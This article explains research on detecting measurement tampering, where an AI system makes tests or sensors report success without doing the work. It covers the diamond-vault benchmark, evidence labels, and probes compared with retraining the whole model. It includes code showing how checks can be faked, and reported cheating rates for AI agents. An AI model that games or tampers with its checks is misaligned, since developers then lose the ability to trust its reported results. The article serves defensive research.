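# Detecting measurement tampering: training a whole model compared with probing a frozen measurement predictor

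## Measurement tampering and the data available for detecting it

Measurement tampering occurs when an AI system makes several checks on its work all indicate success although it has not done the work. These checks, called *measurements*, are yes-or-no tests meant to show whether a desired outcome occurred, such as a sensor reading or a unit test (a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the right answer). Developers rely on measurements because they often cannot observe the outcome itself. For example, reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, which makes the behaviour behind them more frequent. A developer who trains a coding model this way wants to reward correct programs but can only check whether a program passes its tests. A model that forces the tests to pass gets the same reward as one that writes correct code, so further training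 reinforces the tampering.

Researchers usually call such behaviour specification gaming or reward hacking, which both mean scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering more narrowly. The measurements must be good enough that they would not all fail at once by accident, so if all of them are positive and the outcome did not occur, something must have interfered with them on purpose. The boundaries between these terms are not sharp, and the paper's glossary allows the same act to count as specification gaming or as tampering with the reward, depending on exactly how the developer specified the reward.

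AI agents now in use sometimes cheat on their checks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that opened in December 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same tests. These figures also include shortcuts other than interference with the scoring, so they cover more than measurement tampering.

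Roger and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research built four datasets for testing ways to catch tampering. Most of their techniques start by training a language model to predict the measurements and then turn that model into a detector. To do this, a developer can either train a small classifier on the model's internal state, leaving the model unchanged, or retrain the whole model. Retraining can also start from the original model, which was never trained on the measurements. How much these options differ depends first of all on which examples and labels the developer has.

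### The diamond in the vault

The simplest of the four datasets consists of short Python programs about protecting a diamond, a scenario Roger and colleagues took from a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. Each program starts with a vault, an object that holds a list with one diamond in it. A protector, who represents the AI system under supervision, can add items, remove items or change how the vault works, and then a robber can do the same. The outcome of interest is whether the list still contains a diamond at the end.

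Three measurements are meant to show this. The program prints the greatest shine of anything in the vault, which should be 5, then the greatest hardness, which should also be 5, and then a description of the contents, which should include the word "Diamond". An untouched diamond passes all three, and if the robber simply empties the vault all three fail. In simplified form, a less trivial program looks like this:

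```python
vault = Vault(items=[Diamond()])
vault.append(ShinyGlass())   # protector adds a piece of glass
vault.pop()                  # robber takes the last item: the glass
```

The diamond is still there and all measurements are positive. An example of this sort is a *real positive*. The next program also passes every check:

```python
vault = Vault(items=[Diamond()])
vault.insert(0, HardRock())              # a rock as hard as a diamond
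vault.max_shine = lambda: 5              # shine now always reads 5
Vault.__repr__ = lambda self: "Diamond"  # description is now fixed
vault.pop()                              # robber takes the diamond
```

Here the robber has the diamond and the vault holds a rock. The rock passes the hardness check, and the protector has replaced the two functions behind the other checks. An example is a *fake positive* if all its measurements are positive but the outcome did not occur. Roger and colleagues use "real positive" and "fake positive" instead of the usual "true positive" and "false positive" because the terms describe the example, not a model's prediction about it.

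If the protector forgets one of the steps, the tampering shows:

```python
vault = Vault(items=[Diamond()])
vault.insert(0, HardRock())
vault.max_shine = lambda: 5
vault.pop()                  # description now lists only a rock
```

Shine and hardness are still 5, but the word "Diamond" is missing from the description. This example's measurements are *inconsistent*, meaning some are positive and others negative.

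### What people can label and what they cannot

A developer has two sets of examples. The *trusted set* contains easy examples on which people know that the measurements match the truth. The *untrusted set* is wider and harder, and its measurements may have been tampered with. In the diamond data, templates generate the protector's and the robber's actions. Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy templates, none of which can produce a positive measurement once the diamond is gone, and 76 hard ones. Trusted programs use only easy templates, while untrusted programs mix easy and hard ones, and some resemble the second program above.

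Outside toy settings, the split could come from the order of training. A model trained only to imitate human demonstrations acts in ways that people understand, so they can rule out tampering. After reinforcement learning, its actions may be much harder to follow, and people can't be sure whether or when it tampers.

Training a classifier on collected fake positives would require labelling them with some further check, such as a person's judgement, and an AI system that can fool the existing measurements might fool that check too. Making fake positives by hand is also hard, because the people doing so would have to defeat every measurement and still understand the situation well enough to know the truth.

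Asking a capable language model whether the diamond is really there would also work on some of the benchmark's data, and one of the datasets uses GPT-4's answers as the ground truth. But Roger and colleagues are interested in cases where a model can extract more from the raw record of actions than a human can. There, they expect prompting to elicit what humans would believe about the diamond, because the model's training text contains no answers that required more than human understanding.

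The researchers made the benchmark's data, so the ground truth is available. They withheld it from the detectors under test, but used it to score those detectors, to train a comparison classifier that indicates how well a detector could do, and to choose which techniques to put in the main part of the paper.

### Models, embeddings and probes

Here, a *pretrained model* is a language model that has learned to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing or code, but has not been trained on the task. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. This adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes.

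As the model processes a text, it produces a long list of numbers at each position, and such a list is an *embedding* of the text up to that point. A *linear probe* is a very simple classifier on top of an embedding. It multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · e + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

In the first expression, e is the embedding, w is the list of the probe's weights and b is a constant. In the second, e is the base of the exponential function. Training a probe on a frozen model changes only w and b, so the probe can use only information that the embedding already contains and that a weighted sum can extract.

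The main model of interest is the *measurement predictor*, a pretrained model fine-tuned to predict the measurements on both trusted and untrusted examples. Its input is the program with the measurement results blanked out. Keeping track of what is in the vault and which functions have been replaced helps it predict whether the description will include "Diamond". The difference between a real and a fake positive may therefore already be present in its embeddings, although no training label marks it. Roger and colleagues hope this is true and tried to design data for which it would intuitively hold, but they concede that no simple test can confirm it.

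### Partly failed tampering as a substitute

A developer does have the measurement results for every example, including the untrusted ones, and sometimes those results contradict each other. If two cameras watch the vault and an AI system hacks only one of them, the two recordings will disagree. Roger and colleagues argue that such contradictions are typical of tampering. When an honest plan is carried out badly, the outcome fails to occur and all the measurements are negative, whereas a badly executed tampering plan is more likely to produce a mix of positive and negative measurements.

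*Evidence labels* put untrusted examples with inconsistent measurements in one class and all trusted examples, positive or negative, in the other. Training excludes the remaining untrusted examples. In the diamond data, this leaves 3,000 untrusted programs with inconsistent measurements and 5,000 trusted programs.

There is a gap, however, between what these labels mark and what the developer wants to find. Evidence labels mark tampering that partly failed. The developer needs a detector for tampering that fully succeeded, and the training data for the detector contain not one example of it. Whether the detector works depends entirely on how training on the first kind of case generalises to the second. Several different rules fit the training labels, and they part ways only on the examples that matter:

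| Example | Used for | Has something interfered with the measurements? | Do the measurements disagree? | Is the example from the harder set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | training | no | no | no |
| Untrusted, inconsistent | training | yes | yes | yes |
| Real positive | evaluation | no | no | yes |
| Fake positive | evaluation | yes | no | yes |

A classifier that answers any one of the three questions correctly will get every training label right, but only the first question separates real from fake positives. A classifier that has learned to predict disagreement among the measurements passes both as clean, and one that has learned to recognise hard or unfamiliar examples flags both. A classifier could plausibly learn the latter, because all trusted texts in one of the datasets are in very simple English, so sentence length alone would largely separate the training classes.

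The labels do not favour the first question over the others. Which one a detector learns to answer depends on which features are easiest to use in the starting model and how much of it can change during training. The choice between training a probe and training the whole model can therefore matter, as can the choice of starting model. Roger and colleagues also made a variant of one dataset in which the text explicitly states whether the measurements will disagree. On that variant, retraining the whole model gave a much better detector when it started from the pretrained model than from the measurement predictor.

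The table simplifies the diamond data, in which the protector sometimes tampers even though the diamond is safe and a measurement would have been positive anyway. Programs where this happens are common in the training data, but Roger and colleagues removed them from the evaluation data. They reasoned that a developer could discourage tampering equally well with a detector of diamonds or a detector of tampering, so the evaluation should not penalise either detector for its verdict on these cases.

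The supply of inconsistent examples has two further weaknesses. First, some forms of tampering may leave no trace even when they fail, and training that rewards positive measurements favors tampering without traces, so inconsistent examples could become rare just when fully successful tampering becomes common. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could produce partial tampering by hand, which is easier than defeating all measurements at once, or could train a model to tamper in a safe environment. Second, if a third party attacks the measurements and the AI system defends them, signs of tampering are as plausible as when the AI system is the attacker, and evidence labels do not distinguish the two cases.

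### Scoring a detector

A detector gives every example a score, which should be high if the positive measurements look genuine. The *Real vs Fake AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake positive, with a tie counting as half. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a standard measure of how well a score separates two classes.

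If a detector gives three real positives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two fake positives scores of 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one real and one fake positive. The real positives at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than both fakes, while the one at 0.4 scores higher than only the fake at 0.2. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, a perfect detector gets 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank fakes above real positives.

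The calculation includes only examples whose measurements are all positive. Roger and colleagues restrict it this way because an AI system in training has an incentive to make measurements positive, so the more harmful mistake is to reward bad work that looks good. Giving a low reward to a correct program that looks wrong does less harm, since it pushes the system towards programs that both are correct and look correct.

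Including examples with negative measurements would also inflate the AUROC. Of the untrusted diamond programs used for training, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives and the other 50% have at least one negative measurement. A detector that only checks whether all measurements are positive would score about 0.92 at separating real positives from all the rest, because it would rank them above the 50% and tie them with the 10%. On real against fake positives alone, it would score 0.5, which is chance.

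The metric needs no threshold, but in practice a developer would have to choose a score below which to discard examples or send them for inspection. Roger and colleagues tried a rough method for setting this threshold on the diamond data. They fitted two bell curves to the scores of all-positive examples and aimed to miss 5% of fake positives. Their two best probes came close to that target, missing 3.8% and 3.5%.

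### The four datasets

All four datasets are fixed collections of text. Roger and colleagues created the discrepancies between measurements and truth themselves, rather than getting them from an AI system that had learned to tamper, and they describe the datasets as toy versions of the real problem.

*Diamond in a vault*, the dataset introduced above, has eight versions. Each leaves out a random quarter of the hard templates, so researchers can see how much a result depends on the particular tricks in the data.

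*Generated stories* contains GPT-4's stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit by a deadline. Each story ends before anyone carries out the plan. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find on the bank's website, in a call to the bank and in the transaction records. The truth label is GPT-4's answer to whether the money would really be in the account. Some of the untrusted stories are deliberately confusing. In these, the AI earns its money by hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering, or outsiders try to make a successful AI look like a failure.

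Roger and colleagues admit that *Text properties* is artificial and convoluted. Each example gives a passage of text and a list of conditions, and each condition that the passage meets triggers a particular revision. The outcome is whether the passage meets the last condition, whose revision would add joy, predictions and a film reference. The measurements are whether the revised text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference. Revisions triggered by other conditions can also add these.

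*Function correctness* is closest to everyday practice. Each example contains a programming problem, five to ten test cases and a proposed function written by a person or an AI. The measurements are the test results, and the outcome is whether the function is correct in general. Trusted functions have at most four lines. A fake positive is a wrong function that passes every test. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first will pass if the tests only try 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

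| Dataset | Training examples | Trusted share | Fake positives in training | Fake positives in validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 per version | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Generated stories | 3,825 | 11% | 13% | 13% |
| Text properties | 5,313 | 25% | 2% | 21% |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | 10% | 4.5% | 40% |

The training shares are out of all training examples, including trusted ones. For the stories, the paper lists 2,544 examples in its training settings but 3,825 in the main text. Three of the datasets contain far more fake positives in the validation data, which is held out for evaluation, than in the training data. For the diamond data, this is because a developer would not expect to encounter many fake positives in reality, but measuring AUROC precisely requires a good number of them.

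The datasets also differ in how strongly inconsistent measurements indicate tampering. In the diamond programs and the stories, an inconsistency seldom or never has an innocent cause, so it is strong evidence of tampering. In text properties, the measurements can disagree by chance. In function correctness, 45% of the untrusted functions pass some tests and fail others, which an ordinary bug can explain. For example, a function may handle most inputs correctly but fail on an empty list. An evidence label on such a function marks a programming error, so a detector trained on these labels may learn to find errors that tests catch. But the fake positives in this dataset are wrong functions whose errors the tests missed.

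## Three ways to train a tampering detector

Roger and colleagues used evidence labels to train three kinds of detector. They trained a probe on the frozen measurement predictor, retrained the whole predictor, and retrained the original pretrained model.

### Building the measurement predictor

The predictor's input has the word "omit" in place of each measurement result. At each placeholder, a probe predicts the missing measurement from the embedding at that position. Another probe, at the last position, predicts whether all the measurements are positive. Roger and colleagues also take the detector's embedding from the last position, because they think it is the most likely to contain information about the truth. In the function correctness dataset, the number of tests varies between functions, so a single probe predicts every test result, each from its own position.

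Training compares each predicted probability with the recorded result. The measure of error is binary cross-entropy, which for a probability p and a label t of 1 or 0 is

BCE(p, t) = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p).

A prediction of 0.9 costs about 0.11 if the label is 1 and about 2.3 if it is 0, so confident mistakes are expensive. For a text with k measurements m₁, …, mₖ, the loss is

L = 0.7 × (1/k) Σᵢ BCE(pᵢ, mᵢ) + 0.3 × BCE(p₀, a).

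Here pᵢ is the predicted probability that measurement i is positive, and p₀ is the predicted probability that all measurements are positive. The label a is 1 if all measurements are positive and 0 otherwise.

If a program passes the shine and hardness checks but fails the description check, the measurements are 1, 1 and 0, and a is 0. If the model predicts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for the measurements and 0.2 for "all positive", the three errors on the measurements average 0.23, the error on "all positive" is 0.22, and L is about 0.23.

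The paper's main text gives a simpler formula that adds up all the errors without weights, and an appendix gives the weights the researchers used. The difference matters most for function correctness. With ten tests, a plain sum would give the individual results together ten times the weight of the "all positive" prediction, while the weighted version keeps the ratio at 7 to 3 for any number of tests.

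Gradient descent then uses both trusted and untrusted examples to repeatedly adjust every weight in the language model and its probes in the direction that lowers the loss.

The user oliverdk published a rebuilt diamond predictor, *codegen-350M-mono-measurement_pred-diamonds-seed0*, with a log of its training. Each pass through the data took 781 steps of 32 examples, which matches the 25,000 trusted and untrusted programs in one version of the dataset. The loss on held-out examples was lowest after the third pass, at 0.25, and rose to 0.39 by the end of the fifth. Over the same two passes, the AUROC for predicting "all positive" rose from 0.962 to 0.967, so the model ranked examples slightly better even though it had become overconfident.

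A detector that starts from the measurement predictor inherits the details of how that predictor was trained. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the predictors for the diamond and story datasets, trained the same kind of probe on them, and got higher scores than the 2023 paper. They suspect the cause is subtle differences between the predictors, which can come from the random starting values of the new weights and the order of the training data, but they do not rule out a more substantive difference.

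### The objective for evidence labels

To train the detector, Roger and colleagues replace the measurement labels with a single label z, which is 1 if all of an example's measurements agree and 0 if they are inconsistent. A high score therefore means that an example looks genuine, and the score can be used directly to compute the Real vs Fake AUROC.

Let θ stand for all the weights of the language model, e(x; θ) for its embedding of text x at the last position, and w and b for the weights and constant of the probe. The objective is

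J(θ, w, b) = the average of BCE(σ(w · e(x; θ) + b), z),

where the average covers only the examples with evidence labels: the trusted ones, which all have z = 1, and the untrusted ones with inconsistent measurements, which all have z = 0.

In each version of the diamond data, this leaves out 17,000 of the 20,000 untrusted programs: 8,000 real positives, 2,000 fake positives and 7,000 programs with only negative measurements. Including the positives would add examples from the group the detector has to work on, but it would also label 2,000 fake positives as consistent. Roger and colleagues tried this and report that it did not work.

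Including the all-negative programs is easier to justify because they are hard examples with z = 1, so a classifier that only recognises hard examples would no longer fit the labels. Adding such examples worked about as well as the standard version on the diamond data but failed on the stories, possibly because the outsiders in some stories fully succeed in making the AI look like a failure. The measurements are then all negative, and z is 1 despite the tampering.

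The trusted negatives also discourage the detector from just predicting whether all the measurements are positive. The predictor's last embedding must contain the information its own probe uses to make that prediction, so a detector could reuse it. Such a detector would correctly label the trusted positives and the inconsistent examples, whose measurements are not all positive, but it would mislabel every trusted negative. In the diamond data, half of the 5,000 trusted programs are negative, so even with perfect knowledge of the measurements, this shortcut gets only 5,500 of the 8,000 evidence labels right, or 69%.

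The function correctness dataset offers much weaker protection. Only 20% of its trusted functions are negative, and inconsistent examples outnumber trusted ones by about 46,000 to 11,000. The same shortcut would get about 96% of the evidence labels right while giving real and fake positives the same score. It would do less well in practice because the actual predictor is far from perfect on this dataset, but training on the evidence labels would still do little to make a detector learn anything else.

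### One objective, three procedures

Write θₚ for the weights of the pretrained model and θₘ for those of the measurement predictor. The *frozen-predictor probe* keeps the predictor's weights fixed:

minimise J(θₘ, w, b) over w and b.

*Whole-model training from the predictor* lets every weight change:

minimise J(θ, w, b) over θ, w and b, starting from θ = θₘ.

*Whole-model training from the pretrained model* skips the predictor altogether:

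minimise J(θ, w, b) over θ, w and b, starting from θ = θₚ.

The two whole-model procedures minimise the same function, but one trains on the measurements first. That can lead to a different detector because a large network can fit a few thousand labels in many ways, and the solution that gradient descent finds depends on the weights it starts from.

When only the probe is trained, the objective is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. The starting values of w and b therefore matter little if training runs for long enough. The result depends heavily on the embeddings, which come from the frozen predictor.

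The choice of starting model also changes which texts influence the detector. The predictor was trained on the whole untrusted set, including the fake positives, which were labeled "all positive". These examples shape its embeddings even though the evidence labels exclude them. Of the untrusted examples, whole-model training from the pretrained model uses only those with inconsistent measurements, so the detector doesn't process a real or fake positive until someone tests or uses it.

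Roger and colleagues describe one experiment of this last kind as training the entire model "from scratch". They evidently mean starting from a pretrained language model, an option they describe elsewhere in the paper. In machine learning, the phrase often means starting from random weights instead.

Arranged by starting model and trainable weights, the procedures fill three of four possible cells:

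| Starting model | Only the probe changes | All weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement predictor | Frozen-predictor probe, the paper's standard method | Whole-model training from the predictor, a variation in the appendices |
| Pretrained model | No result in the paper | Whole-model training from the pretrained model, a variation in the appendices |

The empty cell would hold a probe trained on evidence labels on top of the frozen pretrained model. The paper understandably leaves it out, because its probing methods all try to use the information a model computes to predict measurements. On the story variant that states outright whether the measurements will disagree, whole-model training did much better when it started from the pretrained model than from the measurement predictor. A probe on the frozen pretrained model could show whether avoiding measurement training is enough for that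 improvement, or whether the model's weights also have to adapt to the evidence labels.

### Models and settings

Roger and colleagues used the smallest pretrained model that could predict each dataset's measurements well. CodeGen is a family of models for writing code, while Pythia and MPT are general language models. The number in each model's name is its approximate number of weights, in millions (M) or billions (B).

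| Dataset | Model | AUROC for single measurements / for "all positive" | Learning rate, whole model | Learning rate, probe | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | CodeGen 350M | 0.97 / 0.93 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 |
| Generated stories | Pythia-1.4B | 0.92 / 0.91 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 |
| Text properties | MPT-7B | 0.84 / 0.75 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 |
| Function correctness | CodeGen 2B | 0.77 / 0.80 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 |

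The AUROC figures in this table are for predicting measurements on untrusted validation data, so they do not measure how well any method separates real from fake positives. The paper reports them inconsistently, with an appendix giving 0.93 for single measurements and 0.96 for "all positive" for the same diamond model, nearly the reverse of the main text. The rebuild by oliverdk reached 0.95 to 0.98 on individual measurements and 0.97 on "all positive". The diamond predictor is accurate by any of these figures. The function correctness predictor is much weaker, although its model is several times larger, because predicting which tests a function will pass is harder.

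An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights. All training used batches of 32 examples and AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero, was 0.02. The researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first 64 training steps for the diamond and function data, 8 for the stories and 1 for text properties.

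The probes' learning rates are 10 to 500 times higher than those for whole models. This is normal, because a new probe starts untrained and has few weights, while large steps in a pretrained model can destroy what it has learned.

Roger and colleagues chose the learning rates to achieve a low validation loss on predicting measurements. They list no separate rate for training the whole model on evidence labels, so that training presumably used the same values. A rate that works well for learning three measurements from 25,000 programs may not be the best for learning a single label from 8,000, so a comparison between a probe and a retrained model partly reflects the choice of learning rate.

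Such settings can matter even for a probe. In the same paper's experiments on the diamond data, a comparison probe trained on the true labels separated real from fake positives better at 16 times the usual learning rate, although its loss was no lower. A developer without true labels would have no obvious way to notice the improvement.

### What a probe can express and what retraining adds

A probe on a frozen predictor can succeed if some weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding is high for genuine examples and low for tampered ones, in which case researchers call the feature *linearly represented*. But an embedding can contain all the information needed to recognise tampering in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

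Suppose that one action swaps the real vault for a fake one and a later action may swap the two again. The measurements are then misleading if exactly one swap takes place. Suppose also that the embedding records the swaps as two numbers, s₁ and s₂, each 1 if that swap happens and 0 if it does not. A probe's score before conversion into a probability is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b, which gives:

| s₁ | s₂ | Tampering? | Score |
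|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | b |
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₁ + b |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₂ + b |
| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ + b |

The scores of the two tampered cases add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores of the two genuine cases. So no weights can make both tampered cases score lower than both genuine ones, and more training data would not help. Adding the product s₁s₂ to the embedding would solve the problem, because s₁ + s₂ − 2s₁s₂ is 1 for exactly one swap and 0 otherwise.

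Training the whole model changes the layers that produce the embedding, so it might capture features that the predictor's embeddings do not represent linearly. Roger and colleagues give this as the main reason to consider it. For the same reason, they report two comparison detectors trained on the true labels. The first is a probe, which shows how much of the truth a weighted sum can extract from the predictor. The second is a fully retrained network, which gives only a loose upper limit because it may learn representations that the predictor never had.

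The predictor may already have learned to compute such a number when it was trained to predict what the program prints, since the output depends on which vault is in place after the swaps. In that case a probe would be enough.

Whole-model training that starts from the predictor can do everything a frozen-predictor probe can, because it could leave the language model unchanged and adjust only the probe. Its lowest achievable loss on the evidence labels is therefore never higher than the probe's. Yet Roger and colleagues report that retraining the whole predictor made detection worse on the diamond and text properties datasets. A lack of expressive power cannot explain this result, so either training stopped at a poor solution or, more plausibly, adjusting the additional parameters produced features that fit the evidence labels but do not generalize to fully successful tampering.

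### What the procedures cost

Training a probe takes little compute because the language model never changes. A developer can run each example through the predictor once, save the embedding and train the probe on the saved numbers. For CodeGen 350M, an embedding has 1,024 numbers, so the probe has 1,025 trainable values and the embeddings of all 8,000 evidence examples take up about 33 megabytes. Training the whole model keeps changing the embeddings, so every example has to go through the model again in each epoch. It also requires working backwards through all the layers to calculate how to adjust each weight.

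By a common rule of thumb, the backward calculation costs about as much as two forward passes. If training on evidence labels also lasts five epochs, the rough costs for one version of the diamond data, in forward passes of a single program, are:

| Procedure | Building the predictor | Training on evidence labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen-predictor probe | 375,000 | 8,000 | 383,000 |
| Whole-model training from the predictor | 375,000 | 120,000 | 495,000 |
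| Whole-model training from the pretrained model | 0 | 120,000 | 120,000 |

If the developer already has a measurement predictor, training the probe takes about one-fifteenth as much compute as either alternative. If the developer only wants to build one detector, training from the pretrained model takes the least total compute because it doesn't require training a predictor first.

The memory needed for training also differs. AdamW stores several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts, and a typical setup needs about 16 bytes per weight. For MPT-7B this is roughly 110 gigabytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for running the model at 2 bytes per weight. Roger and colleagues trained their larger models with software that splits the weights across several processors.

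After training, all three detectors need only the text without the results, so they can score a proposed action before anyone carries it out. A developer might also want the predicted measurements at that point. With a frozen predictor, one forward pass is enough for both the predictions and the tampering score, and the detector adds only a single weighted sum. Nothing in J keeps a retrained model's measurement predictions accurate, so it cannot reliably replace the predictor, and the developer would have to store and run both models.

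The difference in compute grows with the number of detectors. Roger and colleagues suggest combining several detectors in practice, including probes and retrained models. Ten probes on one predictor would still need only one forward pass per text, while ten retrained models would need ten.

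## Results on the four benchmark datasets

In the 2023 comparison, the frozen-predictor probe was the best method on three of the four datasets but did worse than simple baselines on the fourth, function correctness. Retraining the whole model on the same evidence labels made detection worse on two datasets. Roger and colleagues report this result in one sentence and give no scores.

### Baselines and truth-trained detectors

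The probe had to beat two baselines that use no technique designed for tampering. The trusted-data baseline retrains a pretrained model on only trusted examples to predict whether all measurements are positive. In these examples, all the checks pass exactly when the diamond is there. On harder programs, the baseline works if the model predicts whether the diamond is there and fails if it predicts whether the checks pass.

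The all-measurements baseline uses the measurement predictor's probability of "all positive" as its score. A perfect predictor would give every real and fake positive a probability of 1, so the baseline's AUROC would be 0.5. The baseline can only do better if the predictor generally gives fake positives lower probabilities than real ones. For example, a predictor that gives 0.97 to an untouched diamond and 0.85 to a decoy ranks the two correctly, although it gives both a high probability of passing every check.

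The two detectors trained on the true labels, a probe on the frozen predictor and a fully retrained network, are at the other end. The retrained network also starts from the measurement predictor. In the diamond data, fake positives make up 40% of the examples used to train these two detectors, compared with 8% of the ordinary training data. The two detectors therefore have better labels and also train on many fake positives, while the evidence-label probe trains on none.

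The paper's text gives only a few exact detection scores, all for CodeGen 350M on the diamond data, and otherwise describes which methods did better. Error bars for the diamond data show the spread across the eight versions of the dataset, while those for the other three datasets come from resampling the validation examples 1,000 times, which leaves out variation between training runs. The stories dataset has only 675 validation examples, including roughly 108 real and 88 fake positives. With so few positives, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03, so small differences between methods on this dataset are little evidence that one is better.

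### How the probe did

On the diamond data, the frozen-predictor probe reached an AUROC of 0.93. The paper also gives scores for three other methods:

| Method | What changes in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-predictor probe | probe | 0.93 |
| Dirtiness probe | probe | 0.91 |
| Predicting "all positive" without untrusted positives | whole model | 0.90 |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | whole model | 0.89 |

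The dirtiness probe uses the same frozen predictor but learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives. It relies on fakes looking less like trusted examples than real positives do. It does not use disagreement between measurements, yet its score is within 0.02 of the evidence-label probe's. Fake positives in the diamond data are apparently more unusual than real ones, and part of the evidence-label probe's score may come from this rather than from recognising interference.

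Roger and colleagues write in their detailed results that no method comes close to the truth-trained probe on the diamond data, but in their summary table they count four methods as close. This conflict may be partly a matter of wording, because the evidence-label probe scores 0.93 and the maximum is 1, so no method can beat it by more than 0.07. But if the truth-trained probe scored 0.98, for example, it would misorder 2% of pairs and the evidence-label probe 7%, more than three times as many.

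On the generated stories, the truth-trained probe was close to perfect. The evidence-label probe was the best of the methods that don't use the truth, but it was far behind. The paper's closing discussion is again more optimistic and describes the best techniques as almost matching the truth-trained probe. The detailed results and the summary table both show a large gap, so the discussion probably overstates the result.

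The simple baselines either failed on the stories or tended to rank fakes above real positives, and a probe trained on trusted data scored well below 0.5. Some feature associated with success in the trusted stories must be associated with fakery in the untrusted ones. For instance, if successful plans in the trusted stories tend to be detailed, and forged plans are even more detailed than honest ones, a detector that gives detailed plans higher scores will rank the forgeries first.

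Two improvements to the evidence labels made no significant difference, so the gap remained. Roger and colleagues had also asked GPT-4, for each of the three inspections, whether the auditor would see strong evidence of tampering. They used the answers to mark more stories as tampered with, including some whose measurements were all negative. They also stopped counting disagreements in which only the financial records look bad, since these can have an innocent cause.

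The probe did better when the stories were made easier. In one variant, the AI seldom makes money by hacking, no outsiders interfere, and the trusted set contains any story without suspicious words such as "hack" or "fake". The probe solved this variant completely, as far as the researchers could measure. It also worked reasonably well when the only change was that trusted stories no longer had to use simple English. So the probe's trouble with the main version comes largely from difficulties the researchers added on purpose.

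On text properties, the probe scored above chance and notably above the simple baselines, but well below the truth-trained probe. The dirtiness probe also beat the baselines there.

Function correctness reversed the order. Every method scored low, and the simple baselines did better than the probe, which surprised the researchers. They blame mainly the difficulty of the task, since the model predicted neither the test results nor the truth well. That can't be the whole explanation, because prediction on text properties was about as weak:

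| Dataset | Single measurements | "All positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Text properties | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Function correctness, main text | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Function correctness, appendix | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The two sets of figures for function correctness disagree even though they are for the same model. But neither shows that the measurements there are clearly harder to predict overall than those of text properties, where the probe worked. Another possible reason the probe did not work on function correctness is that the predictor never computes whether a function is correct. It could detect only mistakes in the lines that a given test runs. Its embeddings would then contain little information about mistakes that no test reaches, which are what make a fake positive in this dataset.

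### Retraining the whole model

In an appendix on variations of the probe, Roger and colleagues note that one could retrain the whole measurement predictor or even start from a new pretrained model. They report that whole-model training gave worse results on the diamond data and on text properties, but they don't state which starting model this refers to. The predictor seems more likely, because they mention a new pretrained model only as a further step.

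They also don't give the size of the drop, its spread across versions of the data or the learning rate. Their description would fit a fall from 0.93 to 0.92 or a fall from 0.93 to 0.70. They used the true labels to help choose the paper's main techniques, so a variation that scored poorly would naturally end up in an appendix.

Two other results on the diamond data give a little evidence about what may have gone wrong. Exclusion fine-tuning starts from the measurement predictor and updates all the weights. It continues training on the individual measurements but stops training the "all positive" prediction on untrusted examples that pass every check. This is meant to weaken the link from signs of tampering to "all positive" while keeping the link from the diamond itself. The method scored 0.89. A simpler version, which trains only the "all positive" prediction and leaves out the same examples,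 scored 0.90, so the intended mechanism is probably not why exclusion fine-tuning worked.

Detection on the diamond data can therefore be good even when training updates every weight. The simpler version uses all the examples that have evidence labels, plus the untrusted programs whose measurements are all negative. But it labels examples differently, putting trusted negatives in the same class as inconsistent examples, whereas evidence labels put them in opposite classes. If whole-model training on evidence labels scored far below 0.90, the labels must be part of the reason.

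In one comparison on the diamond data, which used only trusted examples, training worked slightly better when it started from the measurement predictor than from the pretrained model. Roger and colleagues had not expected this, because a good predictor already predicts the trusted measurements, so further training on them should change little. Earlier training on untrusted measurements helped here, but on the story variant that states whether the measurements will disagree, starting from the pretrained model was much better.

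Roger and colleagues keep whole-model training open as an option because it could capture features that are not linearly represented. The truth-trained probes' results suggest where this could help. On the stories, the truth-trained probe is nearly perfect, so a weighted sum can already extract the distinction from the embeddings. The evidence-label probe falls short there because its labels lead it to a different weighted sum, and more flexibility would not obviously correct that. On function correctness, even truth-trained detection is poor, so missing linear features are a more plausible obstacle. But the paper reports no whole-model result on evidence labels for function correctness or for the main version of the stories.

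### Does failed tampering leave evidence?

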